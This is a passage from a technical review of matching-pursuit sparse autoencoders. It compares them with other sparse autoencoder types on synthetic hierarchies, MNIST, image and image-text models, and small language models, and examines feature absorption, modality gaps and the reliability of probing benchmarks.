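The tree's levels are orthogonal to each other, which is exactly the structure the MP-SAE is biased toward. As in the two-atom example in the previous section, training can make a child orthogonal to its parent even when their true directions overlap. A test with overlapping parents and children would distinguish recovery of the true features from the effect of this bias, but the tree varies only the overlap between siblings.

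The MP-SAE also uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, while the other three SAEs learn their encoders separately. Shared weights alone make full absorption difficult, because the parent atom can avoid firing on $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ only with separate encoder weights, such as $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$. If its encoder weights must be $\mathbf{p}$, the parent scores 1 and fires. If the dictionary also contains the composite $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, a one-pass encoder would then reconstruct $2\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, and training would penalise the extra $\mathbf{p}$.

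A one-pass encoder with shared weights might do as well as the MP-SAE on much of this tree. Given the true dictionary, an active feature's score equals its coefficient. At a sibling overlap of 0.3, active features score about 1.5 and their inactive siblings about 0.45, so a threshold of 0.7 would misclassify fewer than one in a thousand of either group. At an overlap of 0.6, the inactive siblings score about 0.9, and any single threshold misclassifies several percent. Sequential selection therefore has a clear advantage only at overlaps of about 0.6 and above, but the MP-SAE's exact recoveries were at 0 and 0.3. A ReLU or threshold encoder with shared weights would be the natural control.

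The other models also had to match the true sparsity, whereas the MP-SAE could use as many atoms as it needed to reach its threshold. This may explain why it failed at a sibling overlap of 0.9. With the true dictionary, matching pursuit recovers this tree's codes exactly at any overlap below one, so training must have failed to find the right atoms.

Consider three siblings $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ that overlap by 0.9. With two further directions $e_2$ and $e_3$, orthogonal to each other and to $s_1$, they can be written as

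$$s_2 = 0.9\,s_1 + 0.44\,e_2, \qquad s_3 = 0.9\,s_1 + 0.21\,e_2 + 0.38\,e_3 .$$

An MP-SAE with the orthogonal atoms $s_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ reconstructs all three siblings exactly, using one, two or three atoms. Its squared error is therefore as low as the true dictionary's, and the loss has no penalty for using extra atoms. *From Flat to Hierarchical* observes that at this overlap the MP-SAE selects a single child per parent. An atom like $s_1$ that fires for all three siblings would fit this observation. The same orthogonal solution exists at an overlap of 0.3, but there an atom that matches one sibling explains only 9% of another's energy, compared with 81% at 0.9, so each sibling can more easily get its own atom during training.

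### Giving the pursuit the hierarchy

All these SAEs have to discover the tree from the activations. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, instead supply it in advance and use it to restrict the search. Their dictionary has one atom for each step down a known tree of concepts, equal to the child's embedding minus the parent's. The embedding of a cat, for instance, is the sum

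$$\text{cat} = \text{animal} + (\text{mammal} - \text{animal}) + (\text{cat} - \text{mammal}) .$$

They chose differences to avoid the shortcut that causes absorption. If the dictionary contained the whole "cat" embedding, the sparsest way to represent a cat image would be to use that atom alone, without "animal" or "mammal".

Hierarchical Beam OMP works like OMP but starts at the root and considers only the children of the node it has just reached. A wrong choice near the root would make the choices below it wrong too, so the algorithm keeps several partial paths and discards those with the largest residuals. Considering only children also makes Tropp's recovery condition easier to satisfy, because fewer wrong atoms could be chosen instead of the right one.

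Nguyen and colleagues compared the restricted search with ordinary OMP on an artificial tree with seven levels, three children per node and 3,280 atoms in 50 dimensions. Both methods were given the same dictionary, so neither had to learn the atoms. The restricted search identified the true path with higher precision and recall. Ordinary OMP can choose atoms from unrelated branches, such as "animal" and "vehicle" for the same image. When there are many more atoms than dimensions, greedy selection does not reliably follow a hierarchy, even if the dictionary contains the right atoms.

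The restricted search also recovered paths better than OMP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a WordNet tree of 14 levels and embeddings from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space. These embeddings appeared to support the geometry that the method assumes, because the differences between child and parent were nearly orthogonal to the parent. Part of this follows from how the tree is built. Each parent embedding $m$ is the average of its children's embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_n$, so

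$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (v_j - m)^\top m = 0$$

whatever the embeddings are. The inner products have to average zero within each family, and only their spread around zero says anything about CLIP.

The restricted search needs a correct tree and assumes that each image follows a single path through it. The internal activations of a language model come with neither a known tree nor a guarantee of a single path, and finding the hierarchy is part of the task. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE uses a one-pass encoder and learns the tree during training. It assigns each child atom to a parent and sets the child's coefficient to zero unless the parent fires. It periodically moves child atoms that have stopped firing to new parents, but it still has more dead atoms than other SAEs.

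Two atoms can fire together without belonging to the same hierarchy. In one of Cao and colleagues' Tree SAEs, a parent atom for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", had a supposed child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the parent was only weakly active. The researchers therefore add a second test. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child atom fires, take its weights as the direction of the child concept, and require both atoms to align with that direction.

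This second test cannot detect absorption by itself. If the concept's direction is $\mathbf{a}$, the parent atom $\mathbf{p}$ has a cosine of 0.71 with it, and the child atom passes whether it is the refinement $\mathbf{c}$ (cosine 0.71) or the composite (cosine 1). Only the requirement that the parent fires with the child distinguishes a silent parent from a working one.

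## What does it find in image models and in joint image-text models?

On real data, researchers have to judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, what its atoms respond to, and which atoms it uses together. MNIST is the easiest case to inspect because the inputs are pixels and each atom is a small picture.

### Handwritten digits

In Costa and colleagues' MNIST comparison, the MP-SAE with 1,000 atoms had about half as many weights as the four one-pass SAEs but reconstructed the digits better than all of them at every sparsity level tried. With ten atoms per image, the MP-SAE's reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the one-pass SAEs levelled off.

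The atoms that fire most often look like pen strokes in every SAE except the ReLU one, whose atoms look like whole digits. Ranking atoms by average coefficient instead of frequency makes little difference for the one-pass SAEs. For the MP-SAE, the top atoms are then a different group that look like clean whole digits, and the encoder tends to pick these in its first steps. On a test image of a zero with an extra stroke inside it, the MP-SAE's first two atoms already gave the overall shape, including the inner stroke, and the later ones sharpened the outline. The TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs assembled the same image from many strokes, and the ReLU SAE missed the inner stroke. One-pass encoders have no order of selection, so Costa and colleagues added their atoms from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

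They describe the MP-SAE's behaviour as coarse to fine and see hints of a hierarchy in it. Some of this behaviour follows from the selection rule alone, because matching pursuit takes the largest projection first. Large coefficients would tend to come early even with random atoms.

Training can explain why the early atoms look like digits. Suppose the encoder could pick only one atom. The error would be

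$$\|r_0\|_2^2 - \max_j\,(D_j^\top r_0)^2 ,$$

so training would sort the images into groups and turn each atom towards the direction that best fits its group. This is a form of clustering, and the centre of a cluster of handwritten digits looks like a digit. With ten picks, the first still goes to the atom that best fits the whole image, and the later atoms learn from what it leaves over. A dictionary of typical digits and small corrections is a natural result.

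The frequencies also don't fit a hierarchy of parents and children, in which a parent should fire at least as often as its child. The MP-SAE uses its atoms about equally often, and those with large coefficients slightly less often than the rest. With ten picks from 1,000 atoms, the average atom fires on at most 1% of images. If the digit-like atoms fire that often and are mostly picked first, there are about 100 of them, or ten per digit. A stroke that corrects zeros, sixes and nines is not a child of any single digit-like atom.

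"Coarse to fine" therefore describes the order in which the MP-SAE approximates an image. The one-pass results show that not every SAE trained on MNIST behaves this way. A Matryoshka SAE might, because its shortest prefix also has to reconstruct the image on its own, but the comparison did not include one.

### Four image models

Both MP-SAE papers also compare reconstruction on the four image models from the coherence experiments, using the same dictionaries of 25 atoms per dimension. SigLIP and CLIP were trained on captioned images, DINOv2 on images alone, and ViT on labelled images. The SAEs were trained for 50 epochs on activations from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. DINOv2 produces about 261 activations per image, or roughly 340 million in total.

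On all four models, the MP-SAE explained more variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at comparable sparsity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained only one SAE for each model and sparsity level, but the MP-SAE is unlikely to have done better on all four models by chance.

Dhimoïla and colleagues made a similar comparison on CLIP, which produces a single vector for each image or caption. They trained the SAEs on these vectors for one million images and captions from LAION, a collection gathered from the web. With 20 atoms per input and eight times as many atoms as dimensions, the MP-SAE explained 86% of the variance, compared with 78% for TopK and BatchTopK, 74% for JumpReLU and 69% for ReLU. With 50 atoms per input and a dictionary eight times larger, it explained 93%, compared with 84% for the best one-pass SAEs, and so left less than half as much variance unexplained.

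This is the most consistent advantage of the MP-SAE on image models. We can infer little about the features from it because, as Dhimoïla and colleagues point out, two dictionaries that explain the same amount of variance can describe the activations with very different concepts.

### How varied are the combinations of atoms?

*From Flat to Hierarchical* looks for structure in which atoms fire together. Let each row of $Z$ be the code of one input. The entry of $Z^\top Z$ for two atoms is large if they are often active together with large coefficients. Divide the eigenvalues of this matrix by their sum to get $\tilde\lambda_1, \dots, \tilde\lambda_p$. The effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

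$$\mathrm{erank}(Z^\top Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{p} \tilde\lambda_i \log \tilde\lambda_i\Big) .$$

Two atoms have an effective rank of 1 if they always fire together with equal coefficients, and 2 if they fire equally often but never together.

In the image models, the effective rank of the MP-SAE's codes grew steadily with the number of atoms per input, $k$, while that of the one-pass SAEs soon levelled off. *From Flat to Hierarchical* interprets this growth as a sign that the MP-SAE discovers and separates modules within the representation. Dhimoïla and colleagues instead take a low effective rank to mean that atoms act in groups, and a high one to mean that there is little or no structure. In their smaller CLIP setting, after rescaling the codes so that every atom counts equally, they found an effective rank of 829 for the MP-SAE and between 46 and 85 for the one-pass SAEs.

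We can't tell from the effective rank which of these readings is right. An encoder that picked a few atoms at random from a large dictionary would have an effective rank close to $p$, the highest possible value. Near-duplicate atoms also raise the effective rank. If an SAE splits one feature among ten interchangeable atoms and uses only one at a time, that feature adds about ten to the effective rank instead of one.

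On TinyStories, the small language model from the coherence experiments, the MP-SAE's effective rank rose and then fell as $k$ increased. The ReLU SAE's effective rank declined steadily and levelled off. TopK's declined slowly, then dropped sharply once $k$ exceeded the value used in training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* attributes the MP-SAE's rise to growing variety and its later fall to redundancy.

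The fall in effective rank may come from using a large share of a small dictionary for each input. Suppose an encoder chooses each of 500 atoms independently at random and gives every chosen atom a coefficient of 1. The effective rank is about 480 with 10 atoms per input, 240 with 100, and 44 with 250. As the codes become denser, they become more like the average code, which concentrates the eigenvalues. A comparison with random codes of the same density would show how much of the rise and fall reflects the model's features.

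### Images and captions in one space

CLIP maps images and captions to separate regions of a shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. On COCO, a collection of about 100,000 photographs with five captions each, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between CLIP's average image vector and its average caption vector, for vectors of length one.

SAEs trained on both kinds of vector tend to learn split dictionaries, with some atoms for images and others for text, even where the concept is the same. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measures the split with a modality score for each atom:

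$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]} .$$

A score of 1 means the atom fires only on images, 0 means only on captions, and 0.5 means equally on both. The experiment used COCO and four joint models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2), with five atoms per input. The one-pass SAEs' scores were concentrated at 0 and 1. The MP-SAE's distribution was much flatter, with many atoms near 0.5.

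The paper's hypothesis is that the first atoms chosen remove what is specific to images or to text, so the residual contains more and more of what the two share. For a photograph of a zebra and the caption "a zebra in the savannah", the first atoms would differ, but a later step would choose the same "zebra" atom for both.

Subtraction alone does not obviously make shared content easier to read. Let $g$ be the direction that marks an input as an image and $s$ the direction for "zebra". If the two are orthogonal, then

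$$s^\top (x - c\,g) = s^\top x ,$$

and the zebra atom has the same score before and after the encoder removes $c\,g$. The order matters if $s$ overlaps with $g$, or if several similar image atoms compete for places in the code. A TopK encoder with $k = 5$ could give all five places to atoms close to $g$, whereas matching pursuit removes most of that direction with one pick and has four left.

Scores near 0.5 could also have a less interesting explanation. If late picks only fit what earlier picks left over, and these leftovers are equally common in images and captions, those atoms will fire equally often on both. The score only compares averages, so an atom that responded to photographs of dogs and captions about tax could also score 0.5.

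Matched image-caption pairs can distinguish the two explanations. An atom for a shared concept should fire on both an image and its own caption much more often than on both an image and another image's caption. An atom that fits leftovers would show no such difference. If the hypothesis about order is right, the shared-concept atoms should also come mainly from later picks. Another useful control would be to subtract the average image vector from all image vectors and the average caption vector from all caption vectors, then train a one-pass SAE. If its scores were as flat as the MP-SAE's, subtracting the averages would explain the result without sequential selection.

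### A test with matched pairs

Dhimoïla and colleagues used matched pairs. They chose the MP-SAE because it reconstructs well, each pick can only reduce the error, and, unlike one-pass encoders, it does not discourage similar atoms. The drawback they expected was that it might learn duplicates of strong features to fit noise without incurring an extra penalty.

They call an atom shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy (its average squared coefficient) comes from images. To see which atoms connect images with captions, they split the average inner product between the two reconstructions of a matched pair into contributions from pairs of atoms:

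$$\mathbb{E}\big[(D z_{\text{image}})^\top (D z_{\text{text}})\big] = \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{image},i}\; z_{\text{text},j}\big]\, D_i^\top D_j .$$

The ratio $\rho$ divides the contributions that involve at least one shared atom by those that involve only single-modality atoms. They also measured recall, the share of images and captions for which the closest match in a batch of 256 is the correct one, and how much of it was lost when they removed all single-modality atoms from the codes. These are the results on CLIP:

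| SAE | $\rho$, 20 atoms per input | Recall lost | $\rho$, 50 atoms per input | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 0.13 | 1.71 | −0.02 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 0.06 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 0.05 | 1.77 | 0.02 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2.71 | 0.09 |
| MP-SAE | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| MP-SAE with alignment term | 4.23 | 0.12 | 2.69 | 0.05 |

The plain MP-SAE had the lowest $\rho$ and lost the most recall in both settings. With 20 atoms per input, only a quarter of the alignment between images and captions involved a shared atom, even under this generous definition of "shared". If the MP-SAE were better at finding concepts that images and captions share, it should have outperformed the one-pass SAEs here.

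Part of the inner product is the same for every image and caption, matched or not. Strong single-modality atoms that overlap with each other can contribute to this part and so lower $\rho$. The loss of recall does not have this problem, but an SAE that reconstructs better may start with higher recall and so have more to lose. The comparison with one-pass SAEs also covers only CLIP. On the other five joint models that Dhimoïla and colleagues studied, the plain MP-SAE's $\rho$ ranged from 0.71 to 8.74, and removing its single-modality atoms reduced recall by less than 0.04. Its shared atoms therefore account for most of the alignment on most of these models.

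The alignment term, which rewards the SAE for giving an image and its caption similar codes, raised $\rho$ on all six models. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models, but in its own figures only the increase on CLIP is that large. On the other models, $\rho$ rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. Variance explained hardly changed, falling from 86% to 84% on CLIP and by about one percentage point or less on the others.

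A test on artificial data shows more directly that matching pursuit does not find shared atoms by itself. Dhimoïla and colleagues generated pairs of vectors, each with 20 active features, whose similarities resembled CLIP's. Even when the shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both modalities, the plain MP-SAE learned false single-modality atoms. The average cosine similarity between the activation patterns of the learned atoms and those of their matched true features was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the version with the alignment term. Both versions explained at least 99% of the variance. The test did not include one-pass SAEs, so they might have failed as well.

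### Atoms that mark the modality

Dhimoïla and colleagues report a finding that partly supports the hypothesis in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Every MP-SAE they trained had a small group of very strong atoms for each modality. The atoms in a group are nearly identical, with an average cosine above 0.9, and never fire together. Each group fires on about half of all inputs, which suggests that nearly every image gets one atom from the image group and nearly every caption gets one from the text group. Matching pursuit selects the atom with the largest projection at each step, so these atoms are probably among the first selected, and the MP-SAE seems to remove a modality-specific component early.

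These atoms also encode some content. Some of them respond to recognisable subjects, such as news in captions or electronic devices in images. Greedy selection should favour such atoms for the same reason that it favours composite atoms in a hierarchy. An atom that combines the image direction with a little content scores higher on images with that content than the pure image direction does. Two such atoms can be written as $g + t\,s_1$ and $g + t\,s_2$, where the image direction $g$ and the content directions $s_1$ and $s_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Their cosine is $1/(1+t^2)$, so an overlap of 0.95 corresponds to $t \approx 0.23$. A modest amount of content is therefore enough to distinguish near-duplicates, and removing the single-modality atoms also removes that content, which could explain part of the lost recall. Splitting the modality direction among many atoms would also raise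 the effective rank.

The alignment term makes the separation cleaner, and with it, removing the single-modality atoms reduced the distance between CLIP's average image and caption vectors on LAION from 0.72 to 0.04. Recall fell from 0.88 to 0.76 on CLIP but by less than 0.02 on the other five models. Subtracting each modality's average vector from the reconstructions brought the averages together just as well and raised CLIP's recall to 0.90. But the two distributions stayed about as far apart as before on a measure that compares them as a whole, so the modality gap is more than a constant offset.

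All of this assumes that a shared concept has the same direction in images and in text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) argues that the directions can differ, and that forcing both modalities into one shared SAE then makes the reconstruction worse. It instead trains a separate SAE for each modality and matches their features afterwards. If the two directions for "zebra" have a cosine of 0.5, a shared atom halfway between them has a cosine of 0.87 with each and leaves 25% of the energy in the residual, which points in opposite directions for images and captions. Matching pursuit could pick the shared atom first and then correct it with a single-modality atom, the reverse of the order that *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes.

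## Do the gains carry over to language models?

On image models, the MP-SAE's clearest advantage was lower reconstruction error. The language experiment in *From Flat to Hierarchical* covered one very small model and measured how atoms overlap and combine. It did not test whether they match known concepts. In 2025 David Chanin, the first author of *A is for Absorption*, ran a broader test on Gemma-2-2B, partly to see whether the MP-SAE reduces absorption in a real language model.

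### Seven autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B

Chanin trained seven SAEs on activations from layer 12 of the model's 26 layers. Each had about 32,000 atoms and saw 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. Three of the seven were MP-SAEs:

- One stopped when the residual was shorter than 50, or after 300 steps, and used about 85 atoms per token on average.
- One stopped at a residual of 30, or after 400 steps, and used about 265 atoms.
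- One, the static variant, took 85 steps on every token.

The first two also stopped when the encoder picked an atom a second time. The other four were a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE at each of two L0 values, 85 and 265. The Matryoshka SAEs had inner groups of 2,048 and 8,192 atoms. Anyone can download all seven from Hugging Face's *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*.

The MP-SAEs explained the most variance at both sparsity levels, and the Matryoshka SAEs explained the least. The static MP-SAE did slightly better than the one with a residual threshold at the same L0, which fits the earlier point that a stopping threshold weakens the training signal.

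The order reversed on sparse probing. Chanin trained classifiers on either 1 or 16 atoms, using the labelled text datasets in sae-probes (over 140 by his count, though later papers count 113 tasks). All three MP-SAEs scored clearly below the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in both tests. The MP-SAEs also had much more feature absorption than BatchTopK. Matryoshka had the least, as expected, since it is designed to prevent absorption.

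Chanin's explanation is that absorption improves reconstruction for a given number of atoms, so an encoder better at exploiting it would score higher on reconstruction and worse on the other two tests. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which one composite atom beats a true parent and child when the encoder can pick only a few atoms. He advised people who want to interpret a language model to try BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka SAEs first, though he considered the MP-SAE promising for research on new designs.

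He also cautioned that the analysis was not rigorous. It covers one layer of one model, with one SAE for each setting, and he did not examine what the MP-SAEs' atoms respond to.

### How far to trust the scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later tested most of the metrics in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations released with over 200 SAEs. He found the sae-probes test the most reliable. The accuracy hardly changed when he repeated the test on the same SAE with different random seeds, and a difference in accuracy of more than 0.004 with one atom, or 0.008 with five, was unlikely to be evaluation noise.

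Differences between training runs are a separate source of noise. Chanin trained four very similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. With 1 or 5 atoms, sae-probes could detect some real difference between the variants, but with 16 atoms a different variant scored best for each seed. The test separated SAEs well throughout training when they differed as much as BatchTopK and Matryoshka do. MP-SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs also differ a great deal, so the one-atom result on Gemma is probably real, though the 16-atom result is somewhat less certain.

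Two tests are missing from the Gemma comparison because they were too slow to run on MP-SAEs. Both measure whether an SAE isolates a concept in a few atoms:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender. The evaluator switches off the atoms most associated with gender and checks how much of the confusion goes away.
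- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the atoms that matter most for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether the classifiers for other classes keep working.

The absence of SCR and TPP results matters less than it seemed. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that SCR at its standard setting gave 11 of 35 trained SAEs a higher score than a perfect SAE. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with how well the atoms matched the true features. With 500 atoms switched off, both scores got worse as training went on.

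The audit did not cover the absorption metric, because that metric diagnoses one particular failure rather than measuring overall quality. So the result most relevant to the MP-SAE's original motivation comes from the test with the least independent checking.

### Is the absorption score fair to a greedy encoder?

To compute the absorption score, an evaluator takes a known concept, such as "starts with S", and finds the atom that best predicts it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with ten tokens that fit the concept. If that atom fires on seven of them, and other atoms represent the first letter on the remaining three, the score is 30%. Scores tend to be high when L0 is low, so a fair comparison has to match L0, as Chanin's did.

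An MP-SAE could score well under this procedure. If its dictionary were conditionally orthogonal, the atom for "starts with S" would fire alongside the atoms for particular words, as long as the encoder picked enough atoms to reach it.

The score is harder to interpret when the true directions overlap. Suppose the letter direction $s$ and a word direction $w$ have an inner product of 0.6, and the activation is $0.5\,s + w$. A one-pass encoder with $W = D$ gives the letter atom a score of

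$$s^\top(0.5\,s + w) = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 .$$

Matching pursuit picks the word atom first, with a coefficient of 1.3. The letter atom's score on the residual is then

$$s^\top(0.5\,s + w - 1.3\,w) = 0.5 - 0.18 = 0.32 .$$

If the search stops before selecting an atom with a score of 0.32, the letter atom does not activate. The word atom overlaps with the letter direction, so the test would record absorption even though both atoms in the dictionary are correct. The practical result is the same for someone looking for words that start with S, because the letter atom misses some of them. The test measures these misses correctly but does not show whether the dictionary or the order of selection caused them.

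Near-duplicate atoms create a more serious problem. If a dictionary has two almost identical atoms for "starts with S", a one-pass encoder tends to activate both on every S-word, so the main atom fires on all ten tokens. Matching pursuit picks one and subtracts it, which leaves almost nothing for the other to match. If it picks the main atom on seven tokens and the other on three, the score is again 30%, although no word atom has absorbed anything. An evaluation that treats several atoms together as the main detector would avoid most of this error.

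Chanin said that something about MP-SAEs might make the metric invalid, but could not think what. Order effects and near-duplicates are two candidates, and both are easy to check with the released SAEs. To test for order effects, one could keep the MP-SAE's dictionary, recompute the codes of the missed tokens with more steps or a different encoder, and see whether the letter atom now fires. One could test for near-duplicates by checking whether the atom that fires in place of the main one responds to a single word or to many words with the same first letter.

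Cao and colleagues found more absorption in MP-SAEs than in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, which makes a fault specific to Chanin's training runs less likely. Their finding does not rule out these two problems, because both would affect any test of whether a particular atom fired.

### Two more language models

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison without the absorption metric. They trained MP-SAEs and five other kinds of SAE on layer 9 of GPT-2 small and of Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, using 500 million tokens of web text. They tested three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Their main interest was a new method, ConSDL, which has no learned encoder. For each activation it solves an L1-penalised sparse coding problem in 30 iterations, refits the chosen coefficients without the penalty, and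 discourages atoms that fire together from being too similar.

The probing experiments used the 113 sae-probes tasks and dictionaries with 16 times as many atoms as dimensions, at an L0 of about 128. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

They also measured how much the result of training depends on the random seed. They paired the atoms of two runs one to one by the similarity of their directions. The average cosine of the pairs gives the consistency of the dictionary, and the average correlation between the coefficients of paired atoms gives the consistency of the codes. The last measure in their comparison is the share of usable atoms, those that are neither dead nor near-duplicates. These are the results on GPT-2 small, where the last three columns are averages over all dictionary sizes and sparsity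 levels:

| SAE | Probing, 1 atom | Probing, 5 atoms | Dictionary consistency | Coefficient consistency | Usable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 99% |
| Matryoshka | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 79% |
| ConSDL | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 100% |

The MP-SAE had the lowest probing score of all seven methods on both models. On Pythia-160M it reached 0.67 with one atom and 0.74 with five, compared with 0.72 and 0.80 for TopK. The scores varied by less than 0.01 between seeds. On GPT-2 small with one atom, the MP-SAE's margin over chance was about a third smaller than TopK's.

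This agrees with the result on Gemma, but the comparison put the MP-SAE at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues trained it with 10 or 32 steps, then ran it at test time until it reached the target L0. At an L0 of 128, it took at least four times as many steps as in training. Training with so few steps encourages composite atoms, and the dictionary was not trained to explain the small residuals left for the later steps. Chanin's MP-SAEs did not have this mismatch and still did worse on probing than the other SAEs, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

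Near-duplicate atoms don't fully explain the gap to TopK either. If a concept were merely split among several interchangeable atoms, giving the classifier five atoms instead of one should close much of the gap. The change narrowed the gap from 0.08 to 0.05 on GPT-2 small but widened it from 0.05 to 0.06 on Pythia-160M.

The low share of usable atoms may partly reflect how Choi and colleagues counted duplicates. They averaged the counts at four cosine thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. At the lowest threshold, two atoms for related but distinct concepts could easily count as duplicates, and the MP-SAE is meant to be able to learn such pairs. Some of the 21% may therefore be useful. Duplicates may also slightly inflate the dictionary's high consistency, because they make it easier to find a close match in another run. In one version of ConSDL with many duplicates, removing them lowered dictionary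 consistency on Pythia-160M from 0.84 to 0.79.

### Similar dictionaries, different codes

The MP-SAE's dictionaries were among the most consistent in the comparison, while its coefficients were much less consistent than those of TopK. Greedy selection can produce this combination, because a small change in the input or the dictionary can change the order of the picks. Take the atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the earlier example, which overlap by 0.6, and follow the coefficient of $d_1$ through two picks:

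| Activation | First pick | Coefficient of $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1 + 0.9\,d_2$ | $d_1$ | 1.54 |
| $d_1 + 1.1\,d_2$ | $d_2$ | 0.64 |

The activation contains the same amount of $d_1$ in both cases, but the coefficient of $d_1$ falls by more than half. A one-pass encoder with $W = D$ would give 1.54 and 1.66. The overlap inflates these scores, but they change smoothly. Two training runs with slightly different atoms can likewise differ in their first pick, and then assign quite different coefficients to nearly identical atoms.

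This instability could also lower probing scores, since a classifier that uses one atom has to separate the classes by that atom's coefficient. Further picks or a least-squares refit would bring both coefficients closer to the true value of 1. ConSDL, which refits its coefficients, had the most consistent codes and probed about as well as the one-pass SAEs, so a search for each input does not have to harm probing. ConSDL also differs from the MP-SAE in how it selects atoms and in its penalty on similar ones, and Choi and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters for probing.

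The same comparison included two image models, on which the MP-SAE was among the best at probing. With five atoms, it scored highest of the seven methods on both CLIP (0.57, compared with 0.53 for TopK) and DINOv2 (0.54, compared with 0.53). These scores are areas under a precision-recall curve, which suits rare classes, and are not comparable with the AUROC values for language. Like the language MP-SAEs, the image MP-SAEs took more steps at test time than in training, so neither this mismatch nor sequential selection always leads to poor probing.

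The difference may depend on how large a part of the activation each tested concept accounts for. Most of the image tasks involve identifying the object or scene in a photograph, which probably accounts for a large part of an image model's late-layer activations. Matching pursuit picks large components first, when earlier subtractions have disturbed them least. The topic of a text or the profession of a person may be a much weaker component of any single token's activation, so the encoder would pick it late or not at all. If this is right, the MP-SAE's deficit should be larger for concepts whose atoms it usually picks late. None of the comparisons reports probing scores by order of selection.

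### Unit-length atoms without the residual

Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, keep matching pursuit's scoring with unit-length atoms but drop the residual updates. Their matched-filter SAE first applies a learned linear map and offset to the activation, $v = W_e x + b_e$, and then gives every atom the coefficient

$$c_j = \max(\hat d_j^\top v,\ 0) ,$$

where $\hat d_j$ is the atom scaled to length one. It keeps the $k$ largest coefficients, adds up the atoms with these weights, and applies a second learned map and offset to obtain the reconstruction. Each coefficient is the best non-negative one for its atom alone, as in the first step of matching pursuit, but the encoder computes all of them from the same vector.

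On Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 atoms, 40 or 80 of them active, this SAE beat a TopK SAE and Google's JumpReLU SAEs on the SAEBench version of sparse probing. On the 113 sae-probes tasks it did only marginally better, and with a larger dictionary a Matryoshka SAE matched it at layer 12 and beat it at layer 20. So the larger gain came on the test that Chanin found less reliable. Some of the other SAEs were trained on different data and had only roughly the same L0, and the comparison did not include an MP-SAE.

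Good probing evidently does not require residual updates, but the result does not show that unit-length atoms are responsible. When Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues removed the two linear maps, probing accuracy fell significantly. Without the maps, their method is close to the first step of an MP-SAE applied to all atoms at once. The good results therefore depend on the maps, which the MP-SAE lacks.

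The maps could help in at least two ways. One is by rescaling the reconstruction, since overlapping atoms can make a one-pass reconstruction too long. For the activation $2d_1 + d_2$, the one-pass reconstruction had an error of length 1.63. Multiplying the reconstruction by 0.63 reduces the error to 0.34, less than the 0.48 that matching pursuit leaves after two picks. However, this factor is tuned to a single activation and would be wrong for others.

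The maps can also change which atoms count as similar. If the second map $W_d$ is the inverse of the first, the atom that appears in the reconstruction is $a_j = W_d \hat d_j$, and its score, leaving out the offset, is

$$\hat d_j^\top W_e x = (W_e a_j)^\top (W_e x) .$$

This is an inner product taken after $W_e$ has stretched or shrunk the activation space. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues intend the map to be a learned form of whitening, which evens out variation across directions. Park and colleagues rescale a language model's word vectors for a similar reason. If a few directions with large variance dominate Gemma's activations, an ordinary matching pursuit will pick them early, whether or not they carry much meaning, because removing them reduces the squared error most.

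An MP-SAE could use the same maps by running its pursuit on $v$ instead of $x$. Comparing it with a matched-filter SAE trained with the same maps, data and L0 would isolate the effect of the residual updates. If the MP-SAE still did worse on probing, the updates would be the likely cause. If the gap disappeared, the MP-SAE's poor results on language would be due more to the inner product it uses than to choosing atoms one at a time.

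## Does it separate correlated features, or fit their accidental overlap?

*SynthSAEBench* can show what is wrong with the MP-SAEs' atoms, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose all its features. The MP-SAEs' poor probing scores on Gemma-2-2B don't show this. The benchmark is also far larger than the 20-feature tree on which the MP-SAE did so well.

### The data and the scores

The standard model has 16,384 features, about 34 of which are present in an average input. Their directions start as random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, and a short optimisation then makes them slightly more orthogonal. Base firing probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. When a feature fires, its average strength is between 4 and 5.

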